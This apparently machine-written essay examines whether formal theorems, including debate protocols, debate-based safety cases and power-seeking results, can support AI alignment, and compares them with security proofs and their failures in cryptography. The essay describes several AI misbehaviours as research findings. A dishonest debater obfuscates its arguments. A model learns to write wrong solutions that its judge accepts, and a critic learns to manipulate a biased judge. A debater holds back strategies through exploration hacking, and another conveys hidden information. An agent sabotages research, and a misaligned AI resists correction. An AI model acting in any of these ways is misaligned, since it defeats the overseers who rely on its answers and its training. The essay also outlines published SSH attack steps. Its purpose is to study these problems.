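Nobody has proved or refuted the no-coincidence conjecture, but researchers have proved theorems about other alignment problems. The most developed of these theorems are about debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly, and a person decides which system won. Developers train both systems to win, in the hope that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

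One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This supported the informal claim that people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

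### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows it isn't. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could use that ability to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain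 that factoring is unusually hard. They found no such giveaway in the physics debates.

They also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater. To defend an answer, the debater supports it with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats the process until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to make the answer seem to follow.

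The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest debaters need them too. Whether or not the debater is honest, the judge sees a long argument whose steps look right whenever anyone checks them, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

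1. The estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that this agrees with its own answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The protocol compares the new probabilities with the estimator's earlier one. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of any discrepancy, and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
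4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from there with larger rewards. Human judgement settles the last subclaim.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims that must all be true, and one is false but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage.

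If all 100 subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same dishonest answer, the honest prover wins its bet every time but gains only 0.01, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the main claim. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100. If the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4.

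The main theorem has two halves. In the first, an honest prover has a ρ-stable decomposition and knows the answer to every subclaim. Over a debate with d levels, it earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever the estimator does. In the second half, the prover can use any strategy at all. Some estimator with not too much more computing power can then hold the prover's average payoff to about

(the share of questions it answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1).

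A prover therefore does best by answering correctly. If its arguments are unstable, it may lose even when it is right, but it can't gain by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

### What the theorem requires of training

The difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. With ρ = 100, it is one trillionth, which training would be unlikely to detect.

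Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a well-trained prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% for ε = 1%. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the 95% guarantee requires the prover to know the answers to all its subclaims on all but about 2.4 questions in a million, and its arguments to be stable equally often. Training must also bring both players to within about 2.4 millionths of their best possible payoffs. These conditions are sufficient, so debate might work without them, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

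The phrase "not too much more computing power" can also mean a large increase. The bound on the size of the estimator includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For q = 10, that factor alone is about a billion.

The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that is equally good. The no-coincidence conjecture has a similar gap, since it would guarantee that an advice string exists but not provide a way to find it.

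The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or very similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if the prover were much stronger.

### Is stability a reasonable assumption?

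The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Three other researchers found the error, fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Barnes thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. The aim in those examples was to distinguish a long, fragile but honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same, and a protocol that rejects both gives the honest debater no way to win. Barnes also thought the stability condition was strong, because it excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct.

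Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. This is sensible for medical evidence. For mathematics, they suggest requiring a proof that a computer can check. But many important arguments fall between these cases. For example, the claim that a large program has no security hole depends on every part of the program, and assessing many of those parts takes judgement.

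Four of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater again breaks down its claim, and the second can object that the argument is too fragile or choose a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose the first debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a result. If the majority actually goes the other way, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so the second debater has about a 26% chance of picking a false one at random. It needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which papers are wrong. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 1,024 debates on average, and has a 99% chance of doing so within about 4,700 debates. Checking everything would take 99⁵, or nearly ten billion, judgements. If the first debater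 claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the result, one false claim is enough to reverse it, and the second debater can object that the argument is too fragile.

This protocol removes two weaknesses of the earlier one. Its guarantee holds for each individual question instead of only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on protocols that break down claims in this way. Suppose every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge is a black box, meaning that the protocol can ask for judgements but can't use knowledge of how the judge reaches them. Any such protocol then needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ. A better protocol therefore won't solve the problem of fragile arguments unless it drops one of these assumptions. Li and colleagues doubt that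 the black-box assumption could be dropped completely, because that would be like reading the code for human judgement.

### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an AI agent to do research. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results.

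Their argument has four main claims, and debate theorems contribute to two of them.

| Claim | What a theorem provides | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | Proof that good players of limited size exist | Evidence that training found them and that they are not holding back |
| Good play leads to correct answers | Proof for stable arguments | Reliable judges, and stable arguments for the questions that matter |
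| The error rate stays low during use | Nothing | Further training during use that keeps up with any change |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Nothing | A setting where serious harm takes many bad actions |

Holding back matters because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Training would then appear to have finished even though better play was possible. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. One idea is to use the heuristic explanations that ARC is trying to develop, so this safety case might depend on progress in ARC's programme.

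Their argument for the second claim compares debate with an imaginary process in which a judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that those answers are true, because both papers on the newer protocols represent human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers count as correct by definition.

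Judges could be wrong in ways a debater can exploit. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving imagined people who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. The prover writes and selects the subclaims, so it could phrase them to exploit this bias. Irving agreed that such a bias could make even the full, hypothetical process give wrong answers. A debater might also define the same word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who saw only one of them would not notice.

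The third and fourth claims concern what happens after training. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chose every remaining error to do as much damage as possible. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. The company is probably safe if successful sabotage takes a hundred bad actions, but not if one false result in the right place is enough. The plan also relies on training the agent continually while it works, which would come too late if a single action could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to low-stakes settings and judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

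*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this kind of safety case by comparing it with practice in older industries, where engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Work on alignment safety cases has mostly tried to justify a system that is already built.

### Experiments with debate

Researchers have begun to train models by debate, though with much simpler rules than the theorems require. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6%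 without it, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. They think debate training will probably lead to manipulation of the judge without such restrictions. The early runs are direct evidence that the assumption of a reliable judge can fail. The experiment did not test stability, because it did not break the solutions down into levels of subclaims.

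Other experiments point to further conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic recognized correct answers better than the judge did alone. The difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) matters because, in the safety case, an AI imitates the human judge. If the imitation doesn't respond to good arguments as people do, evidence about human judges won't apply to it.

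A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the debate was harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among equally successful arguments to convey extra information that serves some other aim.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

Debate theorems take human judgement as given. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) instead treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. It extends a line of work that includes Scott Aaronson's 2005 paper on how much two people must communicate before their estimates nearly match.

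In Nayebi's framework, human and AI agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for every objective are within a small distance of each other. They may start with different beliefs. Nayebi proves that in some cases the amount of communication must grow with the number of objectives and agents, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi takes this to mean that nobody can encode all human values in an AI, so people have to decide which objectives matter most.

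To see where such a bound comes from, suppose a person has 1,000 unrelated preferences, each a number between 0 and 1, and an AI must learn each one to within about a thousandth. That takes roughly ten bits per preference, or 10,000 bits in total, about as much as a page of text. A trillion unrelated preferences would take ten trillion bits. So the bound is a serious obstacle only if human values consist of a huge number of separate objectives. If a few principles determine most of them, a short description could be enough. The theorem doesn't show which is true of people, because it takes the number of objectives, M, as given.

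Reaching agreement also would not guarantee alignment. An AI might predict exactly how much a person would value each outcome and have no inclination to bring about the good ones. A deceptive AI could send the same messages as a sincere one, and people who saw only the messages could not tell that its real expectations were different. If somebody fooled both the vault's owner and the AI, the two could agree completely that the diamond is safe when it is not. The lower bound still applies to any plan that needs this kind of agreement.

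### Power-seeking by optimal policies

Many researchers had argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. Turner and colleagues proved theorems supporting a formal version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021).

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Suppose an agent can allow itself to be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If we draw the reward for each of the four outcomes at random in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If staying on led to a choice among 999 outcomes, it would be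 optimal for 99.9% of them. The theorems generalize this example to environments with suitable symmetries.

They measure a state's power, roughly, by the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain from that state, taken over many reward functions. An action that leads to a more powerful state is not always more likely to be optimal, because going to that state can be a detour. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 (the average for the best of three random rewards) is not more likely to be optimal than an action that leads to a state with a power of 2/3 (the average for the best of two).

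To apply the theorems to a real system, we would need to know how its developers chose its reward function and what training produced. Developers don't draw reward functions at random, so even if only one in a thousand makes it optimal to accept being switched off, they can try to pick that one. A trained network is also not an optimal policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends a result to policies within a small margin of optimal, but a network may be far from optimal in situations its training never covered.

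Turner later rejected the use of these theorems as evidence about trained agents. Nobody had found a mistake in the proofs, but he no longer thought an optimal policy was a good model of a trained network. In his later view, reward is a signal that changes a network's weights during training, and the network need not end up pursuing it. If so, knowing which actions would earn the most reward does little to predict what the network will do.

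## Does open-ended review return when people judge a formalism?

Turner lost faith in the power-seeking theorems by comparing the mathematics with the trained networks it was meant to describe, not by rechecking the proofs. ARC has to make the same kind of comparison whenever it writes or revises a conjecture. If people make that comparison by thinking up cases where the formal statement would mislead them, they are playing the builder-breaker game again, with a formal statement in place of a training method.

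### The regress argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Settling a formal conjecture tells us something about safety only if the conjecture is faithful to the safety goal.
2. No proof can establish that it is faithful, because the goal is informal.
3. People therefore test the conjecture by imagining cases where the statement holds and the goal fails.
4. Somebody has to decide which of these cases are plausible enough to count, and builder-breaker review depends on the same decision.

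If all four steps are right, people will again use the plausibility-based stopping rule and call a conjecture faithful once nobody can think of a convincing case against it.

Formalizing the goal as well, an obvious response to the second step, leads to a regress. Researchers could write down an exact version of "the reporter tells the truth about the diamond" and prove that their conjecture implies it, but they would then have to ask whether that version matches what the vault's owner wants. Each further formal statement would raise the same question.

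A proof can at least show that a statement is *not* faithful. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a computer scientist recalls a conversation with a man whose formula supposedly meant that his operating system had no leaks. The computer scientist gave a short proof on the board that every function satisfies the formula, so it would hold for a leaky system too. The man was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove. Hilton's condition that property P must be rare is a similar test for ARC's conjecture. But tests like these can only eliminate statements, because a formula that some systems satisfy and others don't could still have little to do with security.

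### Trying to define interpretability

During ARC's contest for ELK proposals, one participant suggested rewarding a model when people doing "digital neuroscience" on it had an easier time and found more interesting things. Christiano replied that any concrete definition of interpretability written at that time would be easy to break, even one based on human judgement. If training rewarded interesting findings, for example, the model could develop neurons whose only function was to look interesting. People would presumably want the neurons to play some part in the computation, but Christiano had no definition to propose that would ensure this.

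ARC now has a partial candidate, the matching sampling principle (MSP), which a summary of a later talk by Hilton describes as potentially offering a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Decorative neurons would not defeat this definition, because an estimator does well only if it predicts the network's output accurately, and studying decorative neurons doesn't improve its predictions.

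A breaker can still object that the MSP averages over random networks, or that nobody has defined "mechanistic". These objections are serious, but they concern one condition and one word, whereas Christiano's earlier objection applied to every definition anyone might have proposed.

### What a formal statement changes

The fourth step of the regress argument is the weakest, because judging a formal statement differs from judging a training method in several ways.

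Disputes over a formalism are narrower than those in open-ended review. The breaker has to describe an object of a specified type, such as a circuit or a verifier, rather than tell a story about the world, and explain why that object satisfies the formal statement without serving the informal goal.

People can also check without judgement that a counterexample meets the formal requirements. They need judgement only to decide whether it misses the informal goal. When ARC dropped its first circuit conjecture, anyone could verify that running a circuit on seven inputs met the requirements, and hardly anyone would dispute that such a test explains nothing. The judgement is sometimes harder. In the dispute over the formal definition of ontology identification, readers disagreed about whether the definition described the right problem.

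Finally, revisions to a formalism accumulate. Once ARC had switched to reversible gates, the objection that different inputs merge no longer applied. ARC's standards in the ELK contest were less stable.

These replies reduce the remaining judgement but don't eliminate it. How much that helps depends on whether the revisions eventually cover most of what can go wrong. Cryptographers have been revising formal definitions of security for about forty years, so their record provides some evidence.

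### How cryptographers defined secrecy

When Christiano defended his method in 2021, he cited cryptography as a precedent. Early in the field's modern history, he wrote, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. He added that cryptographers still return to stories when they need a new definition, but that most theorists soon move on and spend most of their time on precise problems.

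Semantic security is a formal version of the idea that an encrypted message reveals nothing. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if anything an efficient attacker can work out about a message from its encrypted form, apart from its length, they could work out almost as well without it. The definition covers partial information because learning half of a message, or whether it says yes or no, could be just as damaging as learning all of it.

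Cryptographers usually use an equivalent definition framed as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, such as "attack" and "defend". Somebody picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can be right noticeably more than half the time.

Under this definition, a scheme that lets anyone encrypt messages must include some randomness to be secure, which is easy to miss when telling stories. If the scheme always encrypted the same message in the same way, the attacker could encrypt both "attack" and "defend", compare the results with the encrypted message in question and win every time.

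The game also covers an enormous number of possible attacks at once, because any method of learning the first letter of a message, or whether it mentions a certain name, would give the attacker a way to win. But the rules of the game specify what the attacker can see and do. In a stronger version, the attacker can also submit other encrypted messages and see how the receiver responds. People choosing between the versions have to decide what real attackers can do.

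### A proof about SSH and an attack outside it

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. It sends data in packets, each of which begins with its length, followed by the data and some random padding. In the original design, SSH encrypts the whole packet and attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The receiver uses the tag to detect any change to the packet.

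Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, in *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme* (2002; journal version 2004), found this design insecure because an attacker with enough control over the network could win the two-message game. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions were secure even against attackers who submit altered packets.

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, published an attack that recovers part of the message itself. It works when SSH uses cipher block chaining (CBC), which divides a packet into blocks and combines each one with the encrypted block before it. The attack has four steps:

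1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from somebody's connection and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as the packet's length. It can't check the MAC first, because it doesn't yet know where the packet ends.
3. The attacker sends random blocks, one at a time, until the server has all the data it expects, checks the MAC and reports an error.
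4. The attacker works out the length from the amount of data sent, and converts it into 32 bits of the original message.

The conversion relies on how CBC combines blocks. Let D be what the cipher produces when it decrypts the copied block, a the encrypted block that originally came before it, and b the one that comes before it now. The original message block was D ⊕ a, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The server now gets D ⊕ b. The attacker has seen a and b, so they can calculate the first 32 bits of D ⊕ a from the first 32 bits of D ⊕ b.

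OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, rejected packets with implausible lengths, which reduced the chance of recovering all 32 bits to about 1 in 262,144. Each attempt also ended the connection, so an attacker could retry only if a program kept reconnecting and sending the same secret, such as a password. Albrecht and colleagues still recovered 14 bits from an unmodified server several times.

None of this contradicted the earlier proof. In the model that Bellare and colleagues used, packets had no length field, the receiver decrypted only complete packets, and every failure produced the same error message, so an attacker could not send one block at a time or find out which check had failed.

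One of the SSH variants that had been proved secure would have been at least as vulnerable as ordinary SSH if programmers had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. Albrecht and colleagues could have won the two-message game against it every time. They would choose two messages so that the server would read a length of 0 for one and 32 for the other when it received a copied block. The server rejects a length of 0 immediately, but waits for more data after reading 32. Three other proven variants resisted the attack, though Albrecht and colleagues warned that this did not prove them secure against attacks of the same type.

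Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then built a model that included the missing features. They proved that SSH using counter mode, an alternative to CBC, is secure in this model, given reasonable assumptions about the cipher and the MAC.

This episode supports the replies to the regress argument. The attack's inventors had carried it out, so nobody had to judge whether it was plausible. The attack showed exactly which features the old model lacked, and a new model with those features followed within about a year. But nothing in the original proof indicated that the length field mattered. Albrecht and colleagues found the weakness by looking at how the software worked.

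### Later attacks on SSH

OpenSSH's programmers changed their software so that an attacker could no longer learn the length by counting data. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues showed in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that an attacker could get similar information by timing the server's responses. They also proved security results for three newer ways of encrypting SSH packets, which required them to correct and extend a model that other researchers had designed specifically for SSH.

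Those proofs had a gap too. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) explains that they relied on a false assumption about sequence numbers, which both computers use to count packets. SSH doesn't reset the count when encryption begins, so an attacker can delete a message without anyone noticing.

Suppose the first encrypted packet should be number 3. Before encryption starts, the attacker sends the client an extra message that SSH ignores, so the client now expects number 4. The attacker then deletes packet 3, and the client accepts packet 4 as the first encrypted packet because it has the expected number.

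Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, added this ability to a formal model and used it to compare eight ways of encrypting packets. ChaCha20-Poly1305, a popular method, is insecure even against an attacker who sees only encrypted traffic, while AES-GCM is secure even if the attacker chooses the messages. Formalizing the problem also led them to a new attack, by an attacker who can choose messages, on CBC in SSH's original design, which had seemed unaffected.

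A newer model of SSH doesn't always cover everything the earlier ones did. The 2026 model counts the original CBC design as secure as long as the attacker can't choose the messages, even though that design leaked plaintext in 2009. Both results hold because the 2026 model is about whether an attacker can alter, reorder or delete messages, while the 2009 attack was about reading them. Anyone who wants to know whether SSH is safe to use has to combine results from several models and decide whether they leave anything out.

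Informal analysis can also cover things that a formal model omits. Some methods compute the MAC from the encrypted data, and the original Terrapin analysis rated these methods difficult to exploit because the attack usually garbles the data and makes the receiving program fail. The 2026 model leaves out the receiving program and classifies them as simply insecure.

### Are the proofs still useful?

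Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticized proofs of security since 2004, when they argued in *Another look at "provable security"* that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) collects many cases where somebody broke a system that others had proved secure.

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, went through the same cycle as SSH twice. A 2001 proof left out the padding, and a 2003 attack exploited it. After a repair, a 2011 proof assumed that an attacker can't tell why decryption failed, but a 2013 attack showed that timing could reveal the reason. The designers dropped the CBC encryption mode from the 2018 version.

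A proof about Bluetooth failed because of a much smaller simplification. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and each point has two coordinates. The devices then display six-digit codes, which their owner compares to check that nobody has interfered. A 2009 proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the code depended on all of it, but in the real protocol the code depended only on the first coordinate. Nine years later, two researchers showed that an attacker could replace the second coordinates with zero without changing the codes. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with a secret key of zero, which the attacker knew.

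In other cases the definition was reasonable until people found new uses for the technology. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge one. Koblitz and Menezes imagine an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. After the draw, a cheat looks for a new key that makes the winner's signature count as the cheat's own. This isn't forgery under the 1984 definition, and some signature schemes that meet the definition allow it. In 2015 somebody found that such an attack would work on a draft protocol from Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the developers fixed the protocol before using it.

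Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the others, and that difficulty in completing a proof can expose a weak point in a design. But they object to the confidence that proofs inspire. About twenty years earlier, Victor Shoup had written that a proof essentially rules out all shortcuts, including "ones we have not yet even imagined". Koblitz and Menezes reply that history has repeatedly proved him wrong.

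Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* answered their 2004 paper by arguing that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline. Designers almost never expect the attacks that harm their systems, so they can't rely on listing the attacks they can think of. They should define their goals and assumptions clearly and prove that the system meets the goals if the assumptions hold. Goldreich also prefers simple assumptions, because people can evaluate them more easily than a direct claim that a complicated system is secure.

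Both sides are partly right about attacks that nobody has imagined. A security proof covers every strategy available to an attacker in the model, including those the designers would never have thought of. Builder-breaker review has no equivalent. But the attackers who broke SSH, TLS and Bluetooth did things the models did not allow, and a proof does not cover such actions. Goldreich himself writes that applying theory in practice takes judgement, so both sides agree that some judgement is still needed after a proof.

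### Bugs around verified software

Programmers face the same problem when they prove that software is correct. They write a specification, a formal description of what a program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to handle crashes and network delays. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

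- 11 were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
- 3 were in the tools that check or build the program.
- 2 were in specifications.

One system's proof assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and the system crashed when a request arrived in two. Another proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. An old message that arrived again could overwrite newer data, so a user might see a reply to a question but not the question. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions about the network were false. A bug in one of the tools could also cause the verifier to approve incorrect programs.

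These results are better than the cases from cryptography might suggest. Protocols are very hard to get right, and comparable systems without proofs often have bugs in them. Verification seems to have eliminated those bugs and confined the rest to a few hundred lines of code where the verified program meets everything else. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for that code that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So when people know where the formal part ends, they can concentrate their informal checking there.

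That boundary is easy for a programmer to find, but for ARC it would include the input distribution, the catastrophe detector and the choice of what counts as a catastrophe, none of which fits into a few hundred lines of code.

### Why alignment offers fewer chances for repair

Cryptographers improved their definitions largely because people kept attacking real systems. An attack on SSH has a clear result, since the attacker either recovers the plaintext or doesn't. Researchers can publish the attack, programmers can release a repair, and most users lose nothing in the meantime. But repairs spread slowly. In late 2015, more than six years after the original attack, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* found just over a million servers still vulnerable to it or a variant.

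The failure that worries ARC would be harder to learn from than a broken cipher, because an egregiously misaligned AI would resist attempts to correct or replace it. If a formal guarantee omits something important, the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. Researchers could look for omissions earlier by testing weaker models, or by training a model to misbehave and checking whether it still satisfies the formal statement. These experiments would help, but a weak model may not find a gap that a more capable one would exploit.

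People also agree more about what counts as a failure in cryptography than in alignment. If an attacker reads a password, everyone agrees that the encryption failed. In the vault example, people could disagree about whether an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond is good enough, so they could also disagree about whether a supposed counterexample shows that a formal statement is unfaithful to the informal goal.

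Cryptographers can also change the system to suit the proof. The designers of TLS could replace CBC with a method easier to secure. ARC wants to analyse whatever gradient descent produces, with little overhead, so it can't remove the parts of a network that don't fit its theory.

For these reasons, alignment researchers would have to find more of the omissions by thinking ahead, as the breaker does. The regress argument is therefore stronger for alignment than for cryptography. The Let's Encrypt case shows that people can sometimes find such a problem before anyone relies on the system, but in that case they already knew about that type of attack.

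### When AI settles the formal question

In late 2026, AI systems settled two famous formal conjectures within four weeks. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At one line per second, a person would need more than six months without a break to read it.

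Alpöge acknowledged publishing the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, took a day to certify that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. This protects against the kind of verifier bug Fonseca and colleagues had found.

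The statement is short enough for a mathematician to read in a minute. In Mathlib, it is roughly that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which maps complex numbers to complex numbers. Checking this line mattered because a program can run without errors and still prove a weaker claim than the intended one, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that people used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib.

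This comparison was possible because mathematicians had long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and someone had written it in Lean before it was proved. Mathematicians also know many statements equivalent to it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked whether the new proof could be used to prove some of them. This check would probably have exposed a mistake in the formal statement. Alignment conjectures have no such history. ARC wrote the no-coincidence conjecture after discarding earlier versions, and nobody has a list of established results that a faithful version should imply.

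The other conjecture was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It is roughly the claim that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses is satisfiable. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the ETH about 25 years ago, and hundreds of studies relied on it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a refutation on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day.

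According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the accompanying paper does, though the weaker limit still refutes the ETH. Lean can certify that limit, but a person has to know what the ETH says to see that the difference doesn't matter.

The refutation also shows how much a formal conjecture can differ from the informal belief behind it. Many people would say the belief was that 3-SAT is hard. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables would refute the ETH, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 10³⁰ steps. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the separate P versus NP question, which remains open. Anyone who had used the ETH to represent the claim that large 3-SAT problems are hard in practice would have to work out how much of that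 claim still holds.

In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that researchers used to solve problems and also do the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. AI may now do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, at least until it improves further. Paturi thought that people could still shape the frontier of research. For alignment, that would include deciding which statements are worth proving.

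Fast automated proof greatly shortens one half of each builder-breaker round. If a conjecture has a loophole, an AI might find it in a day, so researchers can revise the wording sooner. But people would still have to decide whether a counterexample exposes a real obstacle or only a loophole, as ARC did with its conjecture about cumulative error. As proofs become easier to find and check, these decisions will take up more of the work. Automation may also help little with the no-coincidence conjecture itself, if ARC is right that the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle it.

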